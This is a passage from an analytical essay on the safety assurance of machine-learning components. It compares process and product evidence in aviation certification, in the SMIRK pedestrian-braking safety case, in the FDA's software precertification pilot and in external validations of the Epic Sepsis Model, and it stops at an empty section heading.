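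The requirements cover distances from 10 to 16 metres. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Even a network that recognised every sign at 16 metres would be too late to prevent the aircraft from crossing the holding position. To show that automatic braking works, the team would have to test the system at longer distances.

### Do the two networks make the same mistakes?

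If each network misread one sign in 100 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one sign in 10,000. If instead the second network misread a tenth of the signs that the first misread, both would be wrong about one in 1,000. The monitor would still catch some of these errors, because the networks can give different wrong answers. Even so, a small amount of dependence can remove most of the benefit calculated by assuming independence.

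Some inputs are difficult for everyone, which is one likely reason why the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together more often than expected. A sign half hidden by snow could likewise mislead both sign networks. The programmers had also worked from the same requirements, as the developers of the two networks did. If the requirements omit night conditions, neither dataset has to contain night images, whichever simulator the team uses.

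The 100 copies of BERT shared many errors, but they also had the same design and training examples. The sign networks have different designs and were trained on different images, which is good reason to expect fewer shared errors, though how many fewer has to be measured.

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that the spread of the overlaps fits with the steps they took to make the networks different. But the overlaps measure how closely the boxes match, not whether both networks misread the same signs. The team could test this by counting each network's errors on the same labelled images and comparing the number of shared errors with the number expected if their errors were independent. An easy test set would produce too few errors to compare, so the team would need harder images, preferably from real airports.

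Regulators may also object to the lower level for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a reduced level for a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. The sign classifier's two different networks and monitor are a stronger justification, so this policy does not clearly rule out its design. An applicant would have to persuade EASA that they justify an exception.

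### Starting from a failure rate

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) examines a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The network comes from Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. A hazard analysis put the detector at level C and set a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 approaches. The developers then had to follow the software process for level C and also estimate the detector's failure rate.

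The final test set contained 3,488 real images from nine flights. No landing contributed images to both the training and test sets. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate certification team keep the test images and give the developers only the results. This process evidence makes leakage less likely, and so makes the test results more trustworthy.

Nine flights are too few to support a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches, which by the 3/n bound would require about 30,000 approaches without a failure. The team instead ran the detector on simulated approaches, using an algorithm to select approaches that would locate the boundary between success and failure. To estimate the failure rate, it then weighted the regions of failure by how often an aircraft would encounter those conditions. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator, so Durand and colleagues propose checking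 the boundary with flight tests.

In their worked example, they stopped the algorithm early, after 33 rounds. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the target. They stopped there to show what an applicant could do next, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, or improving it for the conditions in which it failed. The example gives a reviewer a figure to compare with the target, though it does not show that the detector is good enough. The sign classifier paper has no such figure for the system as a whole.

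Durand and colleagues also want to give less weight to the record of how a model was developed. They argue that the certifier needs to identify the exact model and the test data, while tracing the training data is good practice but may matter less for certification. Certification would then depend mostly on the tests, and therefore on whether the test conditions match those of real flights.

Some learned components allow exhaustive testing. Christensen and colleagues work on collision-avoidance systems in which a large table specifies the correct advice for each combination of positions and movements on a grid. They train a network to reproduce the table in much less memory, check it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a small backup table, which the aircraft's computer checks first. The networks in their best designs reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and the backup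 table supplies the rest. Even a poor network would work with a larger backup table, so a reviewer can know how the system behaves on the grid without seeing the training record. Nobody can make such a table for airport signs because it would have to list every possible image.

### What regulators ask for beyond process

EASA's main concept for learned components is *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers planned actions to show that a team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component "satisfies the applicable requirements at a specified level of performance". The definition therefore covers both the learning process and the resulting component. Applicants must choose performance measures and check them on independent data. They must also give a numerical limit on how much worse the component could perform on new inputs,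 and show that small changes to an input do not disrupt its performance. Initially, EASA will accept only components below level B that learn from labelled examples before installation.

These expectations are not yet binding rules. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also opened a consultation on a new edition of its technical guidance, which now extends to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

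The industry standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is also unfinished. In August 2025, slides from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and supporting information due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

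The notice inviting comments on the draft, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), described it as a "Process Standard". This emphasis worries the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft concentrates on development processes instead of evaluating the component that goes into the aircraft. The FAA has described six characteristics from which applicants should derive requirements:

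- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended operating conditions
- the expected error of its predictions
- statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes after a small change to the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Applicants would then have to provide evidence that the installed system meets those requirements. Five of the characteristics concern the model's outputs, and the last concerns the data behind it. For the sign classifier, the first characteristic would require reporting the accuracy of the whole system, and the second would require tests on images outside the listed conditions.

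The FAA has agreed on a way to certify one small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is level D because the pilots make the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its maker, Collins Aerospace, described the network's design and intended operating conditions, explained how it gathered the data and trained the network, and supplied test results showing that the network met its requirements.

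NASA's 2024 list of recommended evidence, which Schumann co-wrote, adds a condition that the sign classifier study does not address. Developers should show that their performance measures follow from what the larger system needs, and set the limits so that failures are rarer than the safety target allows. They should also reconfirm the trained model's performance after converting it into the program that runs on the aircraft. Under these recommendations, developers who report an average precision of 100% would need to explain how that figure relates to the danger of crossing a holding position.

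*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA covering work from 2021 to 2024, recommends standards specific to AI, better methods for handling uncertainty in models, and further research on monitoring models during operation. The sign classifier has a simple monitor of this kind, which can react only when its two networks disagree.

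In FAA-funded research on the strictest level, DAL A, Paul, Prince and colleagues argue for a system's safety from general properties it should have, instead of going through DO-178C's list of objectives. Their example, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), is a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

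## A complete safety case for a pedestrian-braking detector

Dmitriev and colleagues had to fit their sign classifier into a standard for ordinary software. Safety engineers at the University of York designed a method specifically for learned components and set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers who follow AMLAS build a safety case in six stages and support it with 34 documents, datasets and other items, called artefacts. A Swedish team has published a safety case with all 34 artefacts for a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator.

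Each stage of AMLAS has an argument pattern, a reusable diagram of claims that developers complete with the details of their own system.

| Stage | What the developers have to argue | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component |
| 2. Requirements | Precise requirements for the model capture what the system needs | Expert review or simulation |
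| 3. Data | The data are good enough to make a suitable model possible | Records of how the team produced and checked the data |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the training process are suitable | Development log and the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on new data | Independent tests or mathematical proof |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use | Tests of the whole system, and monitoring |

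The diagram for stage 2 separates process and product evidence, with black squares marking where the arguments about data and training attach. Developers also have to provide at least one test or proof for every requirement. The AMLAS guidance states that it is "not possible to claim that the data alone can guarantee" that a model meets its requirements. The argument about training in stage 4 also includes results from the developers' own tests, so the two kinds of evidence are not completely separate.

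### A braking system for an ideal road

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole AMLAS method to SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system they built as a public example for researchers. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS without its inventors, although the inventors gave them a workshop.

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If it predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then filters out unfamiliar objects by compressing and rebuilding the part of the image around the supposed pedestrian, which works poorly for anything unlike the training images. If the rebuilt image is close enough to the original, and the object passes some common-sense rules, such as not being in midair, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

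The operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Everything takes place in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator, and Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

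### From a hazard to a test result

The team's hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, though the driver might still brake in time. It could also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This *ghost braking* can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the numerical requirements. One requirement allows the component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of the 92,592 images from within 50 metres, or 0.18%. With the filter switched on, the misses rose to 2,927, or 3.2%, still within the 7% limit.

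A reader can therefore follow the requirement from the danger to the measurement. The weak point is the 7%, which Borg and colleagues took from earlier research on a similar problem. The matching requirement of 93% accuracy repeats a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that SMIRK could achieve 93%, but did not derive either figure from a tolerable number of collisions. Under AMLAS, the wider system's requirements should state how much risk is acceptable, but SMIRK's top requirement is only that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

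The independent test results for the four main numerical requirements were as follows.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

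SMIRK also met its requirements for position and speed. It never misplaced a pedestrian by more than 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and it could process at least 19 images per second, against a minimum of 10. The percentages in the first two rows are based on all images, including those without a pedestrian. Counting only images with a pedestrian, SMIRK with its filter found 98.0% within 80 metres and missed 3.4% within 50 metres, so the conclusions do not change.

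As written, the requirement in the last row is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses the pedestrian at most once, which allows 1% of sequences to fail. But the results compare SMIRK with a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. Either figure could be a mistake. If the 1% limit is right, neither version of SMIRK meets every requirement, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the version with the filter misses the pedestrian repeatedly in too many sequences.

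The filter's misses also come in clusters. Within 80 metres, SMIRK with its filter missed 2.0% of pedestrian images. If those misses had been scattered at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would have contained two or more, about a sixth of the observed share. The clustering is consistent with SMIRK's rule that the filter keeps rejecting an object after rejecting it once. Long runs of misses are especially dangerous because the car keeps getting closer. Burton points out that later processing can often compensate for isolated errors, but consecutive errors are harder to detect.

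### The construction worker

The simulator supplied eight pedestrian figures. The developers trained the detector on three, used two for their own tests and reserved three for the independent tests: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The next table shows how many images of each figure SMIRK missed, across all distances.

| Figure | Images with the figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
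|---|---|---|---|
| Business woman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues treat children as the "most troublesome slice" of the data and show that SMIRK still meets its requirements for them. Nearly all the children it missed were more than 80 metres away, where they filled only a few pixels and the requirements no longer applied.

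The construction worker looks like a more serious problem. The filter added 2,546 misses for him, and according to the published counts, all the misses it added were within 50 metres of the car. The three figures followed the same scripted routes, so the worker should appear in about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images from that range, or about 29,000, which means SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of them. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, so SMIRK technically meets it. But the component must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and it is hard to see how a 9% miss rate for one of three figures satisfies both requirements.

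The filter may have treated the worker as unfamiliar because it had trained on a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes. *From Failure to Alignment*, a 2026 paper on requirements for learned components, uses a similar braking system as its example and includes clothing among the variations that can make such a system unsafe.

SMIRK also missed 226 of 1,031 pedestrians at the edge of the picture, or 22%, with the filter on. Borg and colleagues recorded this in the log of known errors that AMLAS requires, and described it as expected because partly hidden pedestrians are hard for any detector.

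### Two collisions in 25 drives

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK braked in all of them, each time as soon as the radar predicted a collision within four seconds. It still hit the pedestrian in two drives, but both counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake.

In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. At a running speed of 3 metres per second, the pedestrian would have met the car after about one second. A car braking hard on dry asphalt can lose around 8 metres per second in that time, but this one lost 0.01. Borg and colleagues note the small reduction but do not explain it. The radar's warning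 may have come too late. The test would not have revealed this, because it measured SMIRK's delay from the moment of the warning.

The team chose the 25 drives from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. This is a sensible way to look for faults but a weak basis for estimating a failure rate. Even if the drives had been a random sample, the 3/n bound would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 12% of cases. The construction worker appeared in four drives, and SMIRK braked each time. If it failed to brake for him in one drive out of eleven, it would still have a 68% chance of braking in all four.

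In another 13 drives, the car approached simple shapes such as cubes and cones, and SMIRK never braked for them. The team then repeated the drives with small random changes and reported that these tests passed too.

### Sorting the 34 artefacts

Most of the artefacts in the safety case are not evidence of either kind.

| Kind | Artefacts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Process evidence | Reviews of the safety requirements and of the data requirements, three datasets, data generation log, data checks, verification log, test scenarios | 9 |
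| Product evidence only | None | 0 |
| Mixed | Model development log, developers' test results, independent test results, whole-system test results, log of known errors | 5 |
| Neither | Seven requirements and descriptions, six argument patterns, six completed arguments, the model itself | 20 |

The datasets are process evidence because they show what the team used for training and testing, not what the detector did with the data. The model is the product, but a reader has to run it to learn how it behaves. Counting it as product evidence would put one artefact in that row instead of none. Either way, only five of the 34 artefacts contain measurements of the detector's behaviour.

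The process evidence makes those measurements more credible. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) calls for test data that are unseen, representative and correctly labelled. SMIRK does well on the first, because the datasets share no pedestrian figures and a separate company led the independent tests. It also does well on labelling, because the simulator generates the labels automatically. Whether the data are representative depends on the intended use, since they represent the simulator's empty country road much better than a real one.

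Some process evidence is missing because the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise threatens the validity of their work. A reviewer would have trouble checking the competence of the people who produced a particular artefact.

### What "complete" means

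Borg and colleagues call their safety case complete because they carried out every stage of AMLAS and can show each of the 34 artefacts. A reader can verify this with a checklist, and the result does not depend on how well the detector performed.

The arguments are more demanding than the checklist. In stage 5, the developers have to argue that the test results satisfy each requirement, which they could not honestly do for a detector that failed. Under AMLAS, they should then return to an earlier stage, where they might collect more data or retrain the model, but might also reconsider the requirement. A completed AMLAS argument therefore gives some reason to believe that the component passed its tests. The unexplained change from 1% to 3% shows how much can depend on a single number, so the reader still has to check how strict the requirements were.

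Even all 34 artefacts would not make a complete safety case for a component in use. The AMLAS guidance says that a complete case also needs evidence that the component keeps meeting its requirements during operation, and refers readers elsewhere for advice on this. SMIRK has no such evidence because it has never operated on a road. AMLAS also assumes that the wider system's safety requirements are correct, so developers have to justify them in a separate argument.

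The title's "ergo" suggests that SMIRK's safety follows from the case. In their conclusion, Borg and colleagues limit the claim to the machine learning in SMIRK and to SMIRK's operating conditions. Within the simulator, the claim is reasonable if 3% was the intended limit and if "safe" means meeting the listed requirements on average. It is much less convincing if the limit was 1%, or if SMIRK has to protect construction workers as well as it protects businesswomen. The case does not show that SMIRK is safe on real roads, and Borg and colleagues do not claim that it does.

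### Simulated people and missing objects

Borg and colleagues give many of the reasons for caution in their own discussion of limitations. They did not systematically analyse which parts of the case would carry over to a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over and the work on data and deployment to change the most. In earlier research, members of the team ran very similar tests in two simulators and got considerably different results.

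Little varies in the simulated images except the pedestrian and the clouds. To check that the data were balanced, the team compared the ages and sexes of its pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the data, close to the 12% of pedestrian deaths that involve children or teenagers. But the data contain only eight pedestrian figures, so the 12.5% is a single child, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. The 202,712 pedestrian images in the independent tests come from just three figures, each following 616 routes. That is about 110 images per walk, many of them nearly identical.

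The evidence that the detector avoids ghost braking is weaker still. A detector learns what a pedestrian is partly from *negative examples*, images of things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road constantly records such things, including signs, animals and rubbish bins, but a simulator contains only what somebody adds to it. The team added cylinders to the training data and found them essential for teaching the detector to distinguish people from simple shapes. The filter then rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the independent test images. This is encouraging, but a deer or a windblown bin bag may look more like a person than a pyramid does.

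These tests had two further weaknesses. The filter worked so poorly at close range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues say that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the whole-system tests.

Under AMLAS, developers who test in a simulator should show that it represents the real operating environment well enough. Independent testers should design their test data by looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. SMIRK's independent testers used new figures and shapes, but the same scripted routes and empty road as the developers. Borg and colleagues describe these systematic tests as a necessary starting point and suggest automated searches for failures as future work.

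### Four contributions to one argument

Burton explains why no single kind of evidence would close these gaps. In this account, faults in the data or the design cause weaknesses in a model. Certain inputs expose those weaknesses and produce errors, and an error becomes dangerous if the rest of the system fails to compensate for it. Burton's four categories of evidence deal with different points in this chain:

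- Direct measurement of how often the whole learned system fails. For SMIRK, this includes the miss rates with the filter on.
- Tests for particular weaknesses in the model, such as the results for children or for pedestrians at the edge of the picture.
- Measures that catch errors during operation, such as SMIRK's filter.
- Measures taken during design, such as choosing better training data.

Burton holds that a single category of evidence is typically not convincing. Direct tests cannot cover every situation, so developers also need to understand the model's weaknesses. Design measures count as evidence only to the extent that the first two categories confirm they worked.

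Burton proposes calculating the share of errors that safety measures catch during operation. SMIRK's filter removed 307 of 330 false detections within 80 metres, or 93%. That figure doesn't account for the 2,762 new misses the filter caused, about nine for every false detection it removed. Some of the false detections were also not safety errors, because the tests counted a correctly spotted child as a false detection if the detector's box overlapped too little with the true one.

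Burton suggests that it may be better to minimise misses and tolerate occasional false detections, because misses are harder to correct afterwards and may be more dangerous. SMIRK's designers instead accepted more misses to reduce false detections, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot undo a sudden emergency stop. Which choice is safer depends on how often drivers would react in time, and the safety case has no data on that.

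Burton writes that even with good evidence in all four categories, a "leap of faith" remains between the measurements and the real failure rate, and that the aim is to make it as small as possible. SMIRK's leap is moderate for a claim about performance in the simulator, but it would be very large for a claim about performance on real roads.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combine process and product evidence differently in the safety-case templates they wrote for the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Their template for a learned sensor has one branch for how developers built it and another for how it performed in real and simulated trials. The development record can provide a starting level of confidence, which the trial results then raise or lower, as in the Bayesian calculations for conventional software. Bloomfield and colleagues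 call the step that combines the branches extremely important and technically challenging.

They also ask developers to write down *defeaters*, reasons a claim might not hold, and to answer each one. Their list for learned sensors includes simulations that are not realistic enough, data that are not diverse enough, trials that leave out critical situations, and performance measures that fail to measure safety. All of these apply to SMIRK if someone wants to use it outside the simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend combining simulations with tests on the actual hardware, on a test track and in the real world, because each has different strengths. A simulator can repeat a near-accident a thousand times without endangering anyone, but the model may behave differently in real life.

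SMIRK's safety case contains many of the facts behind these defeaters, but they are scattered among the requirements, the test tables and the discussion of limitations. If the team had attached each fact to the claim it calls into question, a reader could have seen at once that the evidence for the claim about ghost braking came from only a few simple shapes.

### Gaps that a reader can find

A defender of safety cases could reply that this criticism counts in their favour. Readers can find the mismatch between 1% and 3%, the two collisions and the failures to detect the construction worker because Borg and colleagues published the requirements beside the results and broke the results down by pedestrian. They also released the code and 185 gigabytes of images. Outsiders had no such opportunity to check the Nimrod safety case, which presented unresolved hazards as finished work.

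The reply is right about SMIRK, but it depends on someone doing the checking. Two papers that cite SMIRK are *PCICF* (2025), on recognising pedestrian crossings, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), on driving models that combine vision with language. These citations show that researchers know about the case, but they don't show that anyone has rerun its tests. Borg and colleagues invited others to move SMIRK to a different simulator, which would be a fairly easy way to find out how much the results depend on Pro-SiVIC.

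*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of a vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development, not fully addressing systems that keep learning in use, and relying on manual work. The first criticism matters most for the inference in SMIRK's title, because a safety case that ends before the component enters service cannot show that it stays safe in use. The reliance on manual work also matters, because people have to notice when a limit in one table differs from a limit in another.

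Outside reviewers have also begun to examine AI companies' safety arguments, often with less access than SMIRK's readers have. The SMIRK team recorded its changes to the requirements in a public history, where readers can look for which limit the team intended.

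## Medical software: appraising the developer and measuring the model

SMIRK's safety case covered a single component. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began exploring whether evidence about a company could count towards every piece of software it makes. If the FDA judged a developer excellent, its products would get a lighter review. In a separate case, hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned component, before independent researchers had adequately evaluated it.

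### Precertifying the developer

The FDA's Software Precertification pilot ran from July 2017 to September 2022. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* lists the steps in the plan:

1. The FDA appraises the company's culture of quality and organisational excellence.
2. For each product, it decides whether any review is necessary before sale.
3. If so, it carries out a streamlined review.
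4. After release, the product's performance in real use has to confirm that it is still safe and effective.

In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA names 12 elements of the appraisal, including leadership, staff, risk management, control of suppliers, design, verification and maintenance. Appraisers talked to engineers, clinical staff and managers, and examined the figures each company used to monitor itself. From these appraisals, a workshop, public comments and published research, the FDA collected 250 such indicators and metrics. It sorted them into nine categories, among them complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version).

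Most of this is process evidence about an organisation, as is certification of a company's AI management system, but complaints and defects show how the company's existing products behave. The FDA learned more from indicators of whether a process was working than from written procedures alone. It also found that some companies could show only that they followed their documented processes, while the most mature could cite times when an indicator had led them to improve a device.

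The main argument for appraising the developer is that software changes quickly. Congress set up the current system of device regulation in 1976, and the FDA considers it poorly suited to products that developers update repeatedly. Developers also describe the same company-wide practices in submission after submission. If the FDA appraised those practices once, its reviewers could spend their limited time on each device's clinical results and cybersecurity.

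The argument depends on the FDA's explicit premise that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes "results in high quality, safe, and effective medical device software". McDermid questioned this assumption for software levels.

### Nine companies and few devices

pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* describes PreCert as certifying companies and their processes instead of individual devices and apps. Only nine companies took part, because a federal agency needs special approval to collect identical information from ten or more. The FDA published its findings without linking them to particular companies, so outsiders cannot compare a company's appraisal with the quality of its products.

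The FDA tried the approach in two ways. In the retrospective tests, its staff took products they had already reviewed and considered whether a summary of an appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. A short statement that the company was precertified could work if nobody expected to review the appraisal further. A detailed report could also work if reviewers read it closely. Summaries between these extremes "prompted more questions than they answered".

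In the prospective tests, companies submitted new products through De Novo classification, a route for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The FDA reviewed them in the ordinary way and compared the result with a mock package containing an appraisal and a streamlined review. The mock package did not influence the real decision. Few devices were available for these tests, and the FDA decided that this was not the best way to test the idea. Its report does not give how many devices it compared or how often the two methods led to the same decision.

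There was also a legal obstacle. A De Novo decision sets rules for a type of device, and other manufacturers can then use those rules for equivalent products. A decision based partly on one company's excellence would therefore have applied to competitors that the FDA had never appraised.

The FDA concluded that the programme was not practical under current law and that a new approach would need legislation. It also concluded that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. It needed to do more work to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions because the FDA had deliberately not fixed the criteria in advance.

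Some observers wanted more from five years of work. Jones (2022), in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a mailing-list post whose title misnames the FDA, complained that the report was "free of any 'key findings'". In RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*, the commentator Thompson suggested that the FDA wanted to understand the quality of products beyond what testing could show. That aim is reasonable because tests before release cannot cover every situation.

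A more basic objection is that the pilot could not test its own premise. The FDA designed the programme for companies with a strong record of quality. Even if it had counted every fault in the nine companies' products, it would have had no weaker companies for comparison, so it could not have estimated how often a weak developer earns a high rating. An appraisal also gives all of a company's products the same rating, so it cannot help a reviewer tell the best product from the worst.

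The FDA did not treat an appraisal as proof that a product worked. Every product in the tests went through ordinary review, and the plan included monitoring after release. Monitoring can catch faults that an appraisal misses, but only if someone measures the right thing. A nurse may complain about a false alarm, but if a warning tool stays silent about a patient who is becoming ill, the hospital may not notice that the tool has failed.

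### A warning tool for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

Epic Systems sells the electronic health records that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 using data in the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. A hospital chooses a threshold, and the model issues an alert when a patient's score reaches it. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model using 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems.

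In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an *external validation* of the model, which is a test on patients whose data were not used to develop it, usually at a different institution. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%).

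Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, so it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Epic's own figures as 0.76 to 0.83.

The AUC summarises the model's performance across all possible thresholds. To see what clinicians would experience, the researchers used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model issued alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis.

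| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a *sensitivity* (or recall) of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and in 6,128 of them (88%) the alert was false. Clinicians who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. People who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

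The model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 7% to 12%.

Many of the correct alerts would have given clinicians no new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. These 183 were about one in 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

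### Epic's reply

Epic told Jercich that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup without the analysis and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom the model would probably have identified and clinicians might otherwise have missed.

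The point about the 183 patients is fair, since even a few earlier treatments could be worth many false alarms. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUC would not change. A threshold of 6 was also realistic, because the hospital's operations committee had selected it for real alerts.

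Epic also cited evidence of benefit to patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* mentions a study of 11,500 patients that associated Epic's system with 4% lower mortality from sepsis. Later in 2021, the company discussed a favourable independent study in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, and Case Western Reserve University conducted that study.

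Hospitals ultimately want better patient outcomes, which an AUC cannot measure, and there is little evidence on outcomes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model may have improved them. That study, by Cull and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after alerts began. But it compared periods before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no additional lives were saved.

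### Predictions that followed the doctors

Singh said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and of when it began, and that its analysis was not wrong. Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. Cull and colleagues, who also used billing codes, found an AUC of 0.83, which agrees with Epic's figures.

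In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much timing mattered by changing only which of the model's scores they counted. They used data from 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
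| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) points out that by then clinicians already suspect sepsis. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage.

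The drop is also partly due to the record containing less information about a patient early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So missing information probably explains part of the drop, and reliance on doctors' decisions another part.

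### What a development record could have revealed

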